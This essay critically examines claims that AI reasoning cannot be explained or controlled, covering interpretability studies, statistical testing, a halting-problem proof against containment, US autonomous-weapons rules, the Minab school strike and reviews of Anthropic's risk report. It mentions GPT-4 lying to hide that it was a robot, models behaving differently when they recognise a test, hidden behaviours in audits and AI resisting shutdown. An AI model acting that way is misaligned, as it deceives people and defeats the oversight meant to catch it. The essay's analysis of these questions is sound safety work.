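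Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on interpretability, writes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that he does not expect current research, in interpretability or anything else, to produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems. He used to believe the opposite. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Part of his reasoning is close to Bailey's: he thinks it implausible that anyone could be very confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. But he thinks this also applies to testing systems from the outside, and concludes that developers should use many imperfect methods together. He also says he cannot foresee what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

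Nanda's team therefore now prefers work whose value it can check on today's models over trying to understand a model completely, as Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summed up Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

### New settings and many systems

Bailey could accept all these findings and still reply that armies need to know what a model will do next in untested conditions, and that an explanation of one answer is of limited use if it doesn't show this. In a medical example from Nautilus, a team in Pittsburgh trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk and could go home. One program, which produced readable rules, recommended sending home patients with asthma. These patients had done well in the records only because the hospital always put them in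 intensive care. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but their better overall accuracy would have hidden it.

The strongest evidence for this reply comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI agent looked for odd behaviour in real conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. Google's model Gemma misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The agent traced the error to the names of the function's two inputs. When it changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

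The researchers then asked a second agent to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Sometimes it saw only the conversation, and sometimes it could also consult one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same with predictors from three AI companies, and another AI agent adjusted the set-up overnight without finding any gain. The tools usually detected both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but rarely the causal link between them. One tool's output included this link explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

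This counts against current tools for reading a model's activity, but less against explanation in general. Lindsey and colleagues intervened inside a model in the Texas and California case, but Karvonen and colleagues did not let their predictor do so, because that would have come too close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. Their account of Gemma's mistake also applies to new cases. The names "upper" and "lower" trigger the error too, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppress it. The agent established all this from outside the model, and a full investigation costs one or two dollars. People can therefore explain some of a model's behaviour well enough to predict it, even when they don't know the mechanism behind it.

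These studies leave the other half of Bailey's reply, his distributed AI problem, largely unanswered, because they explain the behaviour of one model at a time. Completely explaining each AI in what Bailey calls "a complex system of complex systems" would not by itself explain what the AIs did together.

### Is explanation impossible in principle?

If "unknowable" means not yet explained, it fairly describes most of what large models do. Researchers are explaining these behaviours one at a time, although Barez and colleagues warn that models' capabilities are growing faster than the tools for explaining them. If the word means unpredictable, its accuracy depends on the case. Researchers can predict the effect of renaming Gemma's inputs, but nobody has shown that they can predict a large model's behaviour in all the situations it might encounter.

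Neither of these findings shows that explanation is impossible. The best support for a limit in principle comes from Barez and colleagues, who argue that any account short enough for a person to follow leaves out some of what the network does, and that researchers do not know how much the missing part matters. Their example is small networks trained on group operations in algebra, such as combining rotations of a square. In 2023 one team published an explanation of these networks. In 2024 another team argued that it was incomplete and offered its own, and in 2025 a third found gaps in both and gave an account that covered them. The explanations improved, but, as in most science, nobody could be sure that the latest was final. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci told Nautilus that an understanding of neural networks might end up looking more like Darwin's *Origin of Species* than Newton's *Principia*.

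Bailey gives little support for the strong claim that AI reasoning cannot be explained. The Great Filter paper calls deep learning "inherently unexplainable" and supports this with a citation and the strange images of Loab. The images show that a model can surprise people, but not that the surprise can never be explained. The Research Short offers only an analogy with complex systems, and his billiard-ball example shows that complexity hinders prediction more than explanation. The name of his later category, "weak inexplainability", also suggests a claim weaker than impossibility.

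The book seems to come closer to an argument. According to McGraw's review for Air University Press, Bailey bases its thesis on the claim that people and machines solve the same problems in different ways. But people can understand a method that is very different from their own. Claude, for example, adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a memorised last digit. Schools don't teach addition this way, yet Lindsey and colleagues could still describe the method in terms a child could follow. Larger problems may not break down so neatly.

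## Does a lack of explanation mean a lack of control?

Even if Bailey is right that nobody will ever explain how advanced AI systems decide, people might still predict and control them, as they do one another. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, made this point in a September 2023 parody. *Why humans can't trust humans* takes Bailey's essay for The Conversation and replaces "AI" with "human", changing little else. In his version, human brains have trillions of parameters that nobody can read. A driver who hits a child cannot examine her own brain to find out why, and her later explanation serves only to "falsely support trust". Downes also finds an equivalent of the human in the loop in governments whose checks and balances require one person to approve what another proposes.

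Most of what Bailey says about AI is also true of human brains, which is a problem for his argument. Unreadable parameters aren't enough to rule out trust, because people trust taxi drivers without being able to read their brains.

In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers point out that people cannot inspect their own 100 trillion or so neural connections and often invent plausible reasons for their actions without realising it. People get by because they question each other, asking for reasons, changing an assumption, or bringing up what the other person said yesterday. Chater and Myers want users to keep questioning AI systems in this way for as long as they use them, since explanation "happens between agents". They admit that a system could pass every such check while deceiving its questioner. This worry is realistic,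 because in *AuditBench* an investigator limited to ordinary chat found a model's hidden behaviour in only about a third of runs.

Bailey had already answered this in the original essay. Humans can predict one another, he wrote, because they share the same human experience, and in the Research Short he traced this to some two million years of evolution. Chater and Myers accept that the difference is real. But shared experience accounts for only part of the trust between strangers. Airline passengers rarely meet the pilot, so they rely on her licence, the airline's record and her wish to get home alive. Licences and records could work for machines too. Airport police already trust sniffer dogs without knowing how the dogs recognise explosives, because trainers have tested them on hidden samples. Penalties are harder to apply to machines, since nobody can send a language model to prison. Bailey's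 answer is therefore a good reason to think that some of the ways people control each other would fail with AI, but not that all of them would.

### Prediction without explanation

People can predict how a system in Weaver's class of disorganized complexity will behave as a whole without following its parts. Bailey's billiard balls are one example, and life insurance is another. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of dying this year, doesn't know who will die, but it can expect about 100 deaths. In 19 years out of 20, the number will fall between roughly 80 and 120. The forecast fails in an epidemic because the deaths are no longer independent. Ten thousand copies of one AI model have a similar weakness because their parameters are identical. An input that causes one copy to fail will probably cause them all to fail.

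Bailey puts AI in the class of organized complexity, where averages can mislead. People can test whether they do for a given system and task. If the system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000, that is about 5%. A tester who sees 3,000 passes in a row can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, without knowing how the system works.

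The same arithmetic limits what testing can show. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and a system with that failure rate making a million decisions a day would still fail about once a day. The tests must also resemble the cases the system will meet, because 3,000 passes on dry roads are no evidence about performance on ice. No number of tests helps if the system can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of the company's own safety case, along with the chance of a model's capabilities changing suddenly with scale.

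In a 2023 essay that Scientific American reprinted, Bailey complained that AI, unlike people, doesn't adjust its behaviour to how others perceive it. Such a system may be untrustworthy by his standard, but it would be much easier to test than one that does adjust.

Explanations are most useful in situations that tests don't cover, so the black box is a real handicap there. But people can still limit a machine that they cannot predict. An electrician fits a fuse without knowing which appliance will fail. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists Bostrom's equivalents for AI, including cutting a system off from the outside world and setting tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous.

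### Goals without intent

In March 2023 Bailey denied that AI has intent, but in May he attributed goals to it. The two papers are compatible if having a goal only means that a system finds another route to a result when somebody blocks the first one. But testers can discover such goals by putting obstacles in the way and watching, so a system with stable goals would be more predictable than the March paper allows.

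The conflict over prediction is sharper. The March paper warns against extrapolating from human experience to AI, but in May, Bailey used instrumental convergence to predict that AI would compete with people for resources and power. He extended the prediction to machines built by extraterrestrials and added that this would not be anthropomorphizing.

Both claims can be true if they concern different levels of detail. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict her moves but can predict that he will lose. Similarly, people might not know what an AI system will do next but still expect it to avoid being switched off. However, the beginner knows that the grandmaster is trying to win, while Bailey's prediction has to hold for unknown goals. It is also weak for modest goals, since a system that aims only to sort some files by noon gains little from power. If he is right, engineers know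 what to guard against, such as attempts to gather computing power or prevent a shutdown.

Bailey is not the only writer on AI risk whose claims are stronger than the support for them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They also found that most conceptions of AI were speculative or modelled on human beings, and that few papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Such weak arguments are a poor basis for certainty that humans will lose control of AI, though they don't show that AI is safe either.

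### Bailey's three surprises

Bailey relies largely on three incidents from 2020 to 2023 as evidence that AI behaves in alarming and unexpected ways. The details make each incident less mysterious than he suggests.

The artist who posts as Supercomposite found Loab while using negative prompts, which push an image generator away from an idea. She began by asking for the opposite of Marlon Brando, got a picture of a logo, and then asked for the opposite of that. She did not name the program, so Bailey's attribution to DALL-E 2 is doubtful. He also writes the prompt as "brando[::-1]", which in the programming language Python only spells the word backwards. People don't agree on what the opposite of Marlon Brando is, so almost any picture would have been a surprise.

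The hospital patient in Bailey's account of the GPT-3 chatbot, for which he cites an article in Wired, was fictional. Staff at Nabla, a French health technology company, typed the patient's lines in 2020 and concluded that GPT-3 was not fit for medical use. Its advice was appalling, but they caught the problem through testing, even though they could not explain the system.

The GPT-4 episode is a poor example of an inexplicable decision. According to OpenAI, the testers had the model reason aloud, and it stated a reason for its deception in plain English, writing that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. OpenAI also reported that the model was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without help, which Bailey doesn't mention when he calls its behaviour malign.

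### Can anyone prove that control is impossible?

Bailey usually argues only that control is hard. Alfonseca and colleagues go further in a 2021 journal paper, arguing that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

The argument starts from the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, a decider, existed. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the decider to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. Contrary runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When run on its own text, Contrary therefore stops if and only if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so the decider cannot exist.

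Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to show that no checker can always decide correctly whether a program will harm people. For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then harms people. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so a checker that was always correct could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

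The proof is sound, but it shows only that no single method can give the right answer for *every* program. Some programs are clearly harmless, such as one that prints the date and stops. A cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. It would block many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one, which is consistent with the theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this approach by definition, because they count a system as contained only if the controller also lets it do everything harmless.

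They do discuss formal verification, the technique of proving things about particular programs, which engineers use for safety-critical software such as train scheduling. They think it could never cover a superintelligent machine that takes in the state of the whole world. That doubt is reasonable in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove it. One of their examples has since turned out better than they expected. A busy beaver is a tiny abstract machine that writes as many marks as possible before stopping, and no general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 there were about 40 five-state machines that nobody had been able to prove would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof.

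The theorem also doesn't support Bailey's link between explanation and control. The imaginary checker has the complete program, so the limit would apply equally to software that engineers wrote by hand and understand line by line. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of such programs on connected machines without proof of safety and are confident in them for practical purposes. They doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

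Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues more broadly that the control problem is unsolvable. He concedes that a simple tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, but concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. For such a system, he thinks people can achieve "Safer AI" but never completely safe AI, and that partial safety is not enough where extinction is possible. He points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. But people can make progress without such a proof, and its absence doesn't prove the problem unsolvable. Yampolskiy also writes that nobody knows the status of the problem "with any degree of confidence", which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion.

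Bailey is right that small risks add up. A system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 40% chance of causing one within 50 years. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% reduces the total to about 5%. Control is not guaranteed in either case, but calling it impossible in both obscures a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone alive at the time.

### Speed and the rules for weapons

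These objections don't refute Bailey's argument from speed, because even a fully explained system could act too fast for anyone to interrupt. But people can still set limits beforehand. A car's airbag inflates in a few hundredths of a second with no human in or on the loop, and engineers control it by choosing what sets it off. This works because they know how it will respond. A fast system that nobody can predict is much harder to limit, and a commander under pressure might remove both the limits and the human reviewers.

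US weapons policy combines human judgement with limits set in advance. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is both narrower and looser than the rule Bailey described. It covers only weapons, and excludes cyber operations and unarmed vehicles. The department kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from 2012, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for leaving such wording ambiguous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

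The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts from this review some weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The department has thus already allowed for weapons that must respond quickly, and has limited the danger by restricting their targets.

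Bailey's summary also leaves out rules that answer some of his concerns. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, and a weapon needs new approval if its algorithms or surroundings change substantially. The directive also calls for technologies that are "explainable by relevant personnel". If Bailey is right about deep learning, many AI weapons should fail that requirement, although the word "appropriate" qualifies it too.

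### Maven and the strike on Minab

The 2026 war in Iran has led to a dispute about how much human decisions matter. Palantir's Maven system analyses data from satellites, drones and other sources to identify possible targets. Brian Hudson writes in the opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

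Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review attributed the strike on an Iranian school to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). That headline overstates AI's role, since AI was only one of the causes they named. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision, and a UN mission cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the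 time, and The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. By late November the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

Much of this is compatible, since a person can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike. If the reported causes are right, the case supports Bailey's fears about haste more than his fears about black boxes. A complete explanation of Maven's calculations would not have updated its satellite pictures. Hudson's main complaint is that no rule forces the Pentagon, after such a strike, to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. Such a rule would restrain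 the people who use AI, whether or not anyone could explain the AI.

### Safe because they are weak

In 2026, AI companies also disclosed cases in which their own agents misbehaved. The evaluation group METR has examined how well one of these companies, Anthropic, can rule out a catastrophe caused by misaligned models. Anthropic argued in its August report that this risk was low, based on experience with earlier models, tests of the current ones and monitoring of their use inside the company. None of these methods requires a full explanation of how a model decides.

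Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was most likely right about the risk, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

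Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger of AI systems taking over AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low for the models of mid-July, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If both reviews are right, people's main protection from these models is that they cannot yet do enough damage, and Anthropic is working to make them more capable.
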